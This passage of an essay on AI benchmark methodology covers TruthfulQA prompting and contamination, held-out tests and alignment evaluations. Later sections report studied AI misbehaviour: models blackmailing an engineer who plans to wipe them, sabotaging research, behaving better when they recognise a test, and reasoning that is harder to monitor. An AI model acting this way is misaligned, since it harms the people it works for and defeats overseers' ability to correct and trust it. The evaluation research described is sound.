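|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Default: six trivia pairs | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Opening of a blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
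| Online chat | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| "Helpful": instructions and the six pairs | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| "Harmful": three answers by a conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The benchmark counts all six prompts as zero-shot, so a score labeled "TruthfulQA, zero-shot" could be anywhere from 12.5% to 58.1% for the same model. The helpful prompt tells the model to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. It nearly triples the share of true answers compared with the default prompt, but raises the share that are both true and informative by only 3.2 points. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from answers that contain nothing false but tell the user little.

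In a footnote, Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote that TruthfulQA "was not designed for use as a few-shot benchmark". They suspected that few-shot scores would overstate how truthful a model is on real-world tasks, but did not test this.

The TruthfulQA paper also warns that a model with a high zero-shot score may not be equally truthful on other kinds of task. The benchmark does not cover long articles or extended conversations with a hostile user. Because its questions did not come from a deployed system, the paper says a score could overestimate or underestimate truthfulness in use.

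### Tests with TruthfulQA questions as examples

Other researchers soon ran the benchmark few-shot. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison known as HELM, acknowledges that the dataset is meant for zero-shot use. But HELM set aside a fifth of the questions, drew five examples from them for each prompt, and tested models on the rest.

Three other papers give scores with and without examples from the benchmark in the prompt. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) covers DeepMind's Gopher models, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) covers their successor, Chinchilla. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) uses LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta.

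| Model | What the score measures | No TruthfulQA examples | With TruthfulQA examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, 7.1B | Choosing the true answer from a list | 23.0% | 22.9% (ten) |
| Gopher, 280B | Choosing the true answer from a list | 29.5% | 43.7% (ten) |
| Chinchilla | Accuracy | 43.6% | 58.5% (five), 66.7% (ten) |
| LLaMA-7B | Written answers, truth × informativeness | 30.5% | 49.5% (from 5% of the questions) |

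The largest Gopher model scored almost exactly the same with ten examples as Chinchilla did with none. A table that listed these two scores without the number of examples would make the models look equally truthful, though Chinchilla leads by 14 points when neither model is given examples and by 23 when both are given ten.

These gains support one reading of the footnote, which is that the few-shot score overstates how truthful the larger models will be for users who don't supply examples, because the zero-shot score is so much lower. A stronger reading is that the examples teach a model to handle this particular test, for instance by rejecting familiar-sounding answers, and do little for truthfulness elsewhere. To test the stronger reading, researchers would have to keep the same examples in the prompt and ask a different kind of question.

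*Inference-Time Intervention* includes an experiment of this type for activation steering. The researchers used TruthfulQA to find a direction in LLaMA-7B's activations that separates true from false answers, then pushed the activations in that direction while the model answered questions from other benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and 4.5 on MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Steering learned from TruthfulQA can therefore help on other benchmarks. The paper doesn't report the same test for examples in the prompt, although they had raised the TruthfulQA score more than steering did.

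*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) found that putting 16 correctly answered TruthfulQA questions in the prompt made Qwen3 models more truthful about topics censored in China. This counts against the strongest version of the suspicion, that such examples help only on their own benchmark, although the examples may have worked for some reason other than their truthfulness. The result also doesn't show that a few-shot TruthfulQA score predicts how truthful a model will be without the examples.

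### A 0-shot test with six examples

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, listed the number of examples for each of its tests. There were 25 for a set of school science questions, ten for a test of common sense, five for MMLU, and none for TruthfulQA.

Clémentine's *added precision for truthfulqa 6 shot*, a later change to the leaderboard's text, corrected the last entry. It added a note that the testing software always puts six examples before each TruthfulQA question, "even when launched using 0 for the number of few-shot examples". These are probably the six trivia pairs from the default prompt, since the number matches.

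If so, the 0-shot label fits TruthfulQA's own definition but not the GPT-3 paper's, which allows no demonstrations. Both definitions had been published before the leaderboard existed, so readers couldn't tell from "0-shot" alone which one applied.

Calling the test "6-shot" creates a new ambiguity, because its six examples are unrelated trivia pairs. In the leaderboard's other entries, the number refers to examples of the task being tested, so "5-shot" for MMLU means five MMLU questions. HELM's five examples for TruthfulQA are likewise TruthfulQA questions. The trivia pairs lowered GPT-3's truth score, while examples from the benchmark raised the scores of several large models by 14 points or more, so a reader could easily be misled into thinking that the six examples helped a model slightly more than HELM's five.

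Giving every model the same six pairs makes a ranking consistent, but it does not show how each model behaves when a user asks a question without them. The pairs may affect some models more than others.

### A flaw that has nothing to do with demonstrations

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, which is easier to score because nobody has to judge written answers. In the original procedure, the tester presents each reference answer separately, calculates the probability the model assigns to it, and compares the results. Many later testers instead showed the model all the options together and asked it to pick one.

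That change made it possible to rule out some false answers without knowing the facts. The creators had written several versions of many answers so that they could recognise them in a model's own words. For the question of where Walt Disney's body is, for example, the false answers include that it is frozen and that it is in suspended animation. Someone who knows nothing about Disney could reject both because they mean nearly the same thing and only one option can be right. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, drew attention to this problem, and in 2025 the creators released a version with two options per question, one true and one false, matched where possible in length and format.

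They compared models on the old and new versions and concluded that models had probably not exploited the shortcut much. Their main evidence was that nearly all models did better with two options than with the longer list, whereas a model relying on the shortcut should benefit from extra options. This evidence is reassuring but fairly weak. Guessing scores 50% with two options and, according to *Scaling Language Models*, 22.6% on the original, so a model could gain a little from the shortcut and still do better on the new version.

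This flaw lies in the options, so it would remain without demonstrations, but demonstrations could make it worse. The prompts in both the Gopher and HELM evaluations listed all the options, and a few solved examples in that format might teach a model to look for the odd one out. This could account for part of Gopher's 14-point gain. Running the two-option version with and without examples would help show how much.

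Some reports alter the test further. *Orca* (2023), which describes a model trained on GPT-4's explanations, uses a version of TruthfulQA that drops questions with fewer than four options and samples four options where there are more. It also warns that nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell how much TruthfulQA material went into GPT-4's training. Improving the options or leaving the prompt empty would not remove this contamination.

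### Zero-shot and few-shot scores side by side

*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports scores both with and without examples for the first chat models in Alibaba's Qwen series, which is one way to avoid arguments about how many to use. It defines a zero-shot prompt as an instruction and a question with no previous examples, which is strict zero-shot. Each cell in the table below gives the zero-shot score, then the few-shot score.

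| Test | Examples in few-shot prompt | Qwen-Chat 1.8B | Qwen-Chat 7B | Qwen-Chat 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 5 | 42.4 / 43.9 | 55.8 / 57.0 | 64.6 / 66.5 |
| C-Eval, Chinese exam questions | 5 | 50.7 / 50.3 | 59.7 / 59.3 | 69.8 / 71.7 |
| GSM8K, school maths | 8 | 27.8 / 19.5 | 50.3 / 54.1 | 60.1 / 59.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning tasks | 3 | 27.1 / 25.0 | 39.6 / 46.7 | 46.9 / 58.7 |
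| HumanEval, programming | – | 14.6 / – | 37.2 / – | 43.9 / – |

Adding examples to the prompt changed the exam scores by less than two points in either direction. On BIG-Bench Hard, examples raised the largest model's score by 11.8 points and lowered the smallest model's by 2.1. On school maths, eight examples reduced the smallest model's correct answers by almost a third. No standard correction could convert between scores with and without examples, because the effect depends on both the test and the model.

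Bai and colleagues used these tests to evaluate what they call aligned models, but the tests measure knowledge and reasoning. They had reservations about how well such benchmarks measure chat models, and also asked people to rank answers to 300 instructions in Chinese.

The layout is also much less useful for comparing developers. Bai and colleagues took their rivals' scores from official reports and from OpenCompass, an evaluation project, and most of those models have no zero-shot score except on HumanEval. Llama 2's chat models, for instance, have only few-shot scores on the other four tests. A reader can see how much examples help Qwen-Chat but not whether they help it more than they help Llama 2.

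For the base models, the Qwen report gives few-shot scores on everything except programming. Its text describes MBPP, a programming test, as zero-shot, but its results table labels it three-shot, so a reader can't be sure how to repeat the test.

The number of examples also doesn't show what the base model had already learned. Bai and colleagues mixed instruction data into pretraining and removed instruction samples that shared a run of 13 tokens with their test sets. This filter guards against copied test questions but not paraphrases.

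Among reports from 2026, Ben Shoham and colleagues' medical tests show the effect of adding examples, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers the effect of adding safety instructions. Neither comparison can replace the other, because a model may respond well to instructions and poorly to examples.

### The Oxford audit

Even when we know exactly what was in a prompt, we still have to ask how far the result applies outside the test. In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues at the University of Oxford published an audit of what alignment benchmarks measure. They separate claims into four kinds: those about the effects of a model's training, its responses to fixed inputs, its behaviour over an interaction, and a deployed system with its users and oversight. They argue that most of the evidence is about responses to fixed inputs, while many of the conclusions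 people draw are about deployment.

The study began with JudgeBench, which tests models that grade other models, and ten other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, IFEval, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. It later added five more, including HELM and SafetyBench. Two trained coders who were not authors scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight features of interaction. These include whether the benchmark tests how a model handles vague requests, lets users steer its work, helps them check its answers, remembers earlier turns and repairs misunderstandings. The coders had to support every score above 0 with evidence from the benchmark's documentation. They agreed on 120 of 128 scores, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

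TruthfulQA and IFEval scored 0 on all eight features. None of the 16 benchmarks received credit for testing whether a model helps users check its answers, and only τ-bench received partial credit for user control over how a model works. The four benchmarks designed around interaction each covered a different set of these features.

Using real conversations did not solve the problem. WildBench draws its tasks from more than a million logs of people talking to chatbots, but scores only one response per task. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people can chat for several turns, yet it scored 1 out of a possible 16, compared with 4 for Chatbot Arena.

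TruthfulQA's score of 0 means only that it was not built to measure these features, and it can still measure whether a model repeats misconceptions. The choice of features also shapes the findings, as Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge, and three of the eight draw on earlier work by members of the same team. The clean result on checking answers depends partly on how the team settled a disagreement over HELM, which one coder gave a 1 for its explanation metrics before the final score became 0. None of this undermines the basic finding that the most widely used tests rarely score what happens over a conversation. But the audit did not record how many demonstrations each benchmark uses, so it can't show how much demonstrations distort scores.

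The team's experiment with different system prompts supports the argument about deployment more directly than the audit does. Coders scored from 0 to 2 how well each answer helped the user check it. With a system prompt that asked for such help instead of the plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.7's average rose from 0.42 to 2.00, GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33, and Llama 4 Scout's fell from 1.25 to 0.50. With only 12 requests per condition, the change for Llama could be chance, but the change for Claude is too large and consistent for that.

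Vishwarupe and colleagues go too far when they add that evidence from a lower level gives an upper bound for claims at a higher one, because a score under fixed inputs can either overestimate or underestimate performance in deployment. Claude scored well below its better-prompt result when given the plain prompt. Similarly, testing a base model without the URIAL prompt would greatly underestimate the assistant that users get with it.

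Vishwarupe and colleagues respond to two objections to testing whole systems. The first is that such tests are harder to standardise. They accept that comparability matters and propose testing every model under the same set of prompts and tools. The second is that companies already monitor their products. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that clicks, retention and completed tasks measure whether a product meets its owner's goals, which may not include helping users to catch its mistakes.

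### What a report needs to state

Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose a six-part template for reports. It covers the level of the claim, the evidence from the model and from interactions, the prompt and tools, the setting of use, and the combinations to which the results apply. "Not measured" is an acceptable answer. The template would expose many overbroad claims, but it doesn't require testers to state where demonstrations came from or how they chose them. Readers need both details to know which kind of zero-shot test the testers ran.

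The table below gives the missing details for GPT-3's score of 20.4% on TruthfulQA, all of which Lin, Hilton and Evans published.

| Detail | GPT-3's 20.4% on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations from the benchmark | None |
| Other demonstrations, including any that software adds | Six trivia questions with answers |
| Instructions or system prompt | None |
| Origin of the prompt | An existing OpenAI prompt with minor formatting changes |
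| Use of test questions to tune the prompt or settings | None |
| Use of the model to select test questions | 437 of 817 questions kept after it failed to answer them correctly with consistency |
| Form of the test | Written answers, with the most likely token chosen each time |
| Scoring | Human judges, with noncommittal answers counted as true |

The first two rows show whether a test was few-shot, strict zero-shot or zero-shot for the benchmark. The fifth row shows whether it was also true zero-shot. The remaining rows give details that might explain why two tests with the same label produced different scores, so anyone comparing models needs them for every model in the table. A report should also print the full prompt, because even a complete description wouldn't let a reader check whether an example resembles one of the test questions.

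## Tests on material kept out of both prompt and training

A reader who has the full prompt can check it for examples that resemble test items, but the model may also have trained on similar examples. If a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of cases resembling a safety test, the effect of that training remains when the prompt is empty, much as the effect of Askell and colleagues' prompt remained after context distillation. The inflation formula p(b − a) also applies to similar examples in the training data, but outsiders usually cannot determine p.

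Test material can also be more or less distant from the training data. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks. A tester could show it the training forks photographed from new angles, a new fork of similar design, or a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a transparent table, against the light. The essay compares most evaluations to the new fork of similar design, which is only slightly outside the training data. Training a chatbot and hoping its good behaviour will carry over to running the world is closer to the wooden fork.

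### Deleting copies

The simplest precaution is to delete test questions from the training data. Searches for exact overlap, such as Bai and colleagues' 13-token filter, miss paraphrases and don't work on very short questions. "Who plays max voice in a goofy movie" has eight words, so it might not contain 13 tokens.

Filters that compare meaning catch more paraphrases, but someone has to choose a similarity threshold. A lenient threshold lets through a maths problem with new names and numbers, while a strict one also removes ordinary material on the same subject, and the model may then do worse because it has learned less about it.

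Training text can also affect a test result without resembling the test, and a search for duplicates would not flag such text. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning and had some unwanted traits, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in one contrived scenario. Filtering out training examples that showed such traits often worked poorly. Engels and Nanda traced the blackmail and the date confusion largely to the model that had written the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the behaviour, but dropping the prompts did not.

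### Holding out a whole kind of task

In 2021, two projects kept entire families of tasks out of fine-tuning. For one of them, FLAN, Google's researchers started with a base model of 137 billion parameters. They rewrote about 60 datasets as instructions and sorted them into 12 clusters, one of which was natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). To test FLAN on inference, they trained a version on other clusters only, so neither the prompt nor the fine-tuning data contained an example of the task. When neither model was given demonstrations, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

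The BigScience research collaboration trained T0 using one fixed split that held out four task families, including inference and sentence completion. T0 had only 11 billion parameters but matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. Both results are good evidence that fine-tuning can improve performance on kinds of tasks it did not include.

However, the boundaries between task families are a matter of judgement. A model trained to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing has already learned much of what natural language inference requires. FLAN and T0 also started from models pretrained on a large amount of web text, and nobody had removed the held-out tasks from it. Today's assistants are trained on so many kinds of work that a developer would struggle to name a common task left out.

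Chen, Wen and Kirchner apply a similar idea to safety in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, search for training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. They could see the benchmarks' names but not the test questions, and nobody told them about a further, held-out benchmark.

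The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

For example, a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents optimised the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. It therefore ranks below a method that closes half of each gap.

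For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A likely reason is that a narrow trick can satisfy one benchmark, but several benchmarks with different formats and sources are harder to satisfy without a broader change in behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it was no longer an independent test of those methods. They therefore ran another test with Petri, an open-source tool in which a model plays out adversarial scenarios with the model under test over one or more turns. The Petri results played no part in choosing the methods, and the chosen methods still did better than the baseline on almost every type of failure and conversation length.

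Many of these benchmarks are public, so Opus 4.8 may have learned some of their questions in its own training. Chen and colleagues had a monitor reject any method that used benchmark data, but the monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it could be less likely to notice if the agent unknowingly paraphrased a benchmark question.

### Separate pools and new questions

Testers need to keep demonstrations apart from the test questions. A random split, like the one HELM used for TruthfulQA, prevents the same question from appearing in both groups but can still leave near-copies, like those Lewis and colleagues found in standard datasets. Splitting by source is safer. Ouyang and colleagues did this by keeping all of a customer's prompts in the same group. Testers can also keep questions that share a template or an author together, and set aside a third group for choosing the demonstrations. These precautions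 don't help if the model has already been trained on the test questions.

New questions can solve both problems, at least for a while. In 2024 Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 school maths problems in the style of GSM8K, and kept it private. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the originals, while the leading models of the time lost little. Training contamination is a natural explanation for the larger drops, though training heavily on problems written in GSM8K's style could produce the same pattern.

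Outsiders cannot check private questions for errors or for a biased choice of subjects, and anyone who tests a closed model through its developer's servers has to send the questions to the developer. New questions of a familiar type also remain close to the training data. New maths problems can reveal that a model memorised old ones, but its response to a new request for bomb instructions is weak evidence of how it will behave as an agent with access to a company's email.

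### Looking for traces of training contamination

When the training data is secret, testers have to look for signs of it in the model's outputs. They can give the model the first half of a test question and check whether it completes the rest word for word. They can also check whether the model gives the published order of the questions a higher probability than almost any shuffled version. That order is often arbitrary, so if it does, the model has probably trained on the published file. Both checks rely on memorised text and can miss paraphrases.

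CoDeC, a method from 2025, uses demonstrations to detect whether a model trained on a dataset. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to an item from the dataset, then adds a few other items from the same dataset to the prompt and measures again. The probability usually rises if the dataset is unfamiliar, because the added items reveal its format and vocabulary. If the model trained on the dataset, the probability tends to fall, because the added items supply little new information and may disrupt a memorised continuation. The contamination score is the share of items whose probability falls.

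In an invented example, demonstrations raise the average log-probability per token of an unfamiliar item from −2.0 to −1.7 and lower that of a memorised item from −0.6 to −0.8. If 90 of a dataset's 100 items behaved like the memorised one, the dataset would score 90%. The difference between the two items fits the theory that demonstrations are evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing, since a model that has memorised the document has little left to infer.

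The method needs token probabilities, which many companies do not provide for their models. Its score describes a whole dataset, so it cannot establish that the model saw a given question. Training on a different dataset with the same format might also raise the score. The score also does not measure how many points contamination added to a benchmark result. A fall in *accuracy* is not equivalent evidence of contamination. Eight examples reduced the smallest Qwen-Chat model's maths score, but they may simply have confused the model.

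### Giving every model the same practice

Another approach is to even out the different amounts of practice that models have had. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proposed fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant examples before comparing them. On exam questions and school maths, newer models had outscored older ones trained with the same amount of computation, but this advantage largely disappeared after the fine-tuning. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) extended the comparison to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, and found that rankings from different benchmarks agreed much more closely after fine-tuning than before.

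Suppose Model A scores 78% on a test and Model B scores 70%. After both train on the same practice set, A scores 80% and B scores 82%. A's original lead probably came from earlier practice, and B may be the better model to fine-tune for this task.

Equal practice is less suitable for comparing the alignment of finished assistants. Users get the model as released, so they need to know how it behaves without the extra training. Practice on a safety test may also teach a model to pass that test and change little else, which would hide differences in how models behave outside the test.

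### Reading the gap between familiar and held-out cases

A tester who has both kinds of question can compare the scores directly. Suppose a model behaves well in 80% of 400 familiar cases and 62% of 400 held-out ones. The gap is 18 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 400 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 400) ≈ 0.031

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 12 to 24 points. A gap this large is very unlikely to be sampling noise.

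The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, which is often false. If each set consisted of 40 templates with ten variants each, and results within a template had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would almost double and the interval would run from about 6 to 30 points. Writing more templates reduces this uncertainty much more than adding variants of the same ones.

Even a precisely measured gap may not come from familiarity alone. The held-out cases may be harder, perhaps because their writers wanted to find failures. One remedy is to run a reference model that has trained on neither set. If it scores 75% on the familiar cases and 65% on the held-out ones, difficulty could explain about 10 of the 18 points, leaving 8 for familiarity. If the two models' errors were independent, the uncertainty interval around those 8 points would run from about −1 to 17. A suitable reference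 model is also hard to find, because one old enough to be free of contamination may do badly on different kinds of cases.

A better remedy is to match the items. The problems in GSM1k, for instance, were matched to the originals on the number of steps in the solution and on how often people solved them. A tester can also write a twin for each familiar case, with the same structure and difficulty but different details. Suppose the model passes both versions of 56% of 400 pairs, only the familiar version of 24%, only the new version of 6%, and neither version of 14%. The scores are still 80% and 62%, but the interval for the difference narrows to about 13 to 23 points, because each familiar case is now compared with its own twin.

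Matched items can also isolate the feature that triggers a failure. Dubiński and colleagues exposed conditional misalignment by changing a road trip to a fishing trip and keeping the rest of the question the same. The model trained on some poisonous fish recipes did as well on TruthfulQA as the original model, so a standard benchmark that doesn't mention fish did not reveal the problem.

### Training on the test and training on something else

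Safety researchers usually want to know whether a change in training carries over to situations unlike the training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on scenarios in which a model acting as an agent can pursue its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In the best-known scenario, the model reads a company's emails, learns that an engineer plans to wipe it, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96% of the time.

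The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training, then measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypots, which are traps that gave it opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime. The model had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so its pretraining data could not have included them.

| Extra training | Approximate size | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
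|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar traps, with the assistant declining | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar traps, with the assistant also explaining its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar traps had surprisingly little effect. Kutasov and colleagues then improved the answers by having the model write them with an extra instruction in the system prompt, such as a statement that it was deeply opposed to deception, and deleting that instruction before training. This resembles context distillation. In the new answers, the model reasoned about the ethics of the situation instead of just passing over the opportunity, and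 training on them reduced the failure rate to 3%.

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, and the assistant only gives advice. The assistant has no tools or chance to misbehave, yet training on this data did as well on the honeypots as training on 28 times as much data resembling them.

Training on look-alike traps did not reduce misaligned behaviour on a separate automated audit, which covers a broader range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger look-alike sets. The honeypot scores alone would have made the larger look-alike set and the advice seem equally good.

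This is strong evidence that training close to a test can improve the score without a comparable improvement elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that data unlike the test is better in general, because the two sets also differed in subject, size and the way Claude wrote the answers. The advice worked better than the plainest look-alikes only after Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The quality of the explanations may therefore matter at least as much as how different they are from the test.

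The researchers also checked the honeypot scores while trying many versions of the data. The scores therefore influenced their choice of advice data, even though none of the advice resembled a honeypot. For that reason, the chosen version's honeypot score probably overstates its performance a little, and the audit gives a fairer comparison.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Only two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on the look-alike traps. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero after this training, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training material.

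Other data unlike the test also helped. In one experiment, a large collection of documents about the constitution, along with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. When the researchers then trained versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning, those that started out better aligned remained so. In another experiment, the model improved somewhat faster on the honeypots when chat-based safety training included tool descriptions and more varied system prompts, even though the tools were never useful for the task.

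In the same study, Kutasov and colleagues suggest why the earlier safety training had not carried over. Almost all of it consisted of chats without tools, and they think that in an agent's role the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In a matched version of the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour was evidently tied to the name.

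Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, so the statement carries weight, but it summarises experience and gives no rate. The statement is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, where one kind of training generalised and another did not, but it counts against assuming that the successful recipe will work for other traits. Chen and colleagues' results are more encouraging, with improvements on held-out tests for all ten failures, but those failures were well defined and most of the models were small.

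### Models that recognise a test

A held-out test can still mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better for that reason. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses a case from the pre-release audit of Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. When Lindsey's team used activation steering to suppress the model's representation of being in a test, some misaligned behaviour returned.

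Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on traps similar to those in the test, so its perfect score could have come from that training, from recognizing the test as artificial, or from both. These explanations are hard to separate because training on thousands of artificial traps might also teach a model to recognize them. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. The pretraining data of newer models may also include the published scenarios and the many discussions of them, so a test can leak even if nobody deliberately trains on it.

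The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to read its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model might recognise a test without writing anything that shows it. Steering does not depend on such signs, but it requires access to the model's activations, and the added vector may change more than the model's assessment of whether it is being tested.

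### Scenario tests and their judges

Audits and scenario tests also need a judge for long, open-ended conversations. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, used a model as the judge for a benchmark of 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, resistance to shutdown and long-term sabotage. They generated many of the scenarios with automated tools and wrote others by hand, drawing on real incidents. In many scenarios, a simulated user applies more pressure if the model begins to give way. In one, the user claims experience with a startup accelerator to get the model to withdraw its criticism of a flawed business plan.

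Claude Opus 4.5 rated 24 models on a scale of 1 to 5, with 4 or above counting as a pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 90.0% of the scenarios, Opus 4.5 passed 89.9% and GPT-5.2 passed 87.1%, while Mistral Large 3 came last with 42.8%. The two highest pass rates therefore went to the judge itself and another Claude model, but an additional analysis by Petrova and Burden found negligible bias towards Claude models.

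To check the judge, Petrova and Burden had people rate 50 of the conversations, with five ratings for each. The average human score and the judge's score correlated at 0.84 and were within one point of each other 84% of the time. That is good agreement for ranking models, though a difference of one point can turn a pass into a fail. When the scores were grouped into pass, borderline and fail, people and the judge agreed on 70% of the conversations.

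The people and the judge agreed much less about what had gone wrong. Each scenario has a list of specific failures, and both marked the ones they saw. Their overlap, measured by an F1 score from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match), was 0.69 for good behaviours but only 0.11 for failures. The 0.11 is imprecise because the sample included only eight clear failures. Still, a developer would be unwise to rely on the judge's list of faults when repairing a model.

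People found the scenarios fairly realistic, rating them 4.10 out of 5 on average, and 3.86 for how likely they were to occur in real use. This does not show that models found them realistic. In OpenAI's replay study, GPT-5.2 labelled almost all traditional tests as tests. If it did so here, its high score may be partly due to recognising the test. The models averaged 4.83 on the scenarios about evaluation awareness, but a model could score well on these even if it recognised them as tests.

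A high score here also does not rule out weaknesses that another audit could find. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 scored almost the same, 4.66 and 4.65, although Kutasov and colleagues found Sonnet 4.5 much more prone to misbehave far from its training data. The 904 scenarios may be too close to that data to separate the two models, or the judge may have missed subtle failures. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that model judges may share blind spots with the models they assess.

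The researchers released all the scenarios so that others could reproduce and extend the work. However, this lets the scenarios into the training data of later models, so testers will need new scenarios to assess those models.
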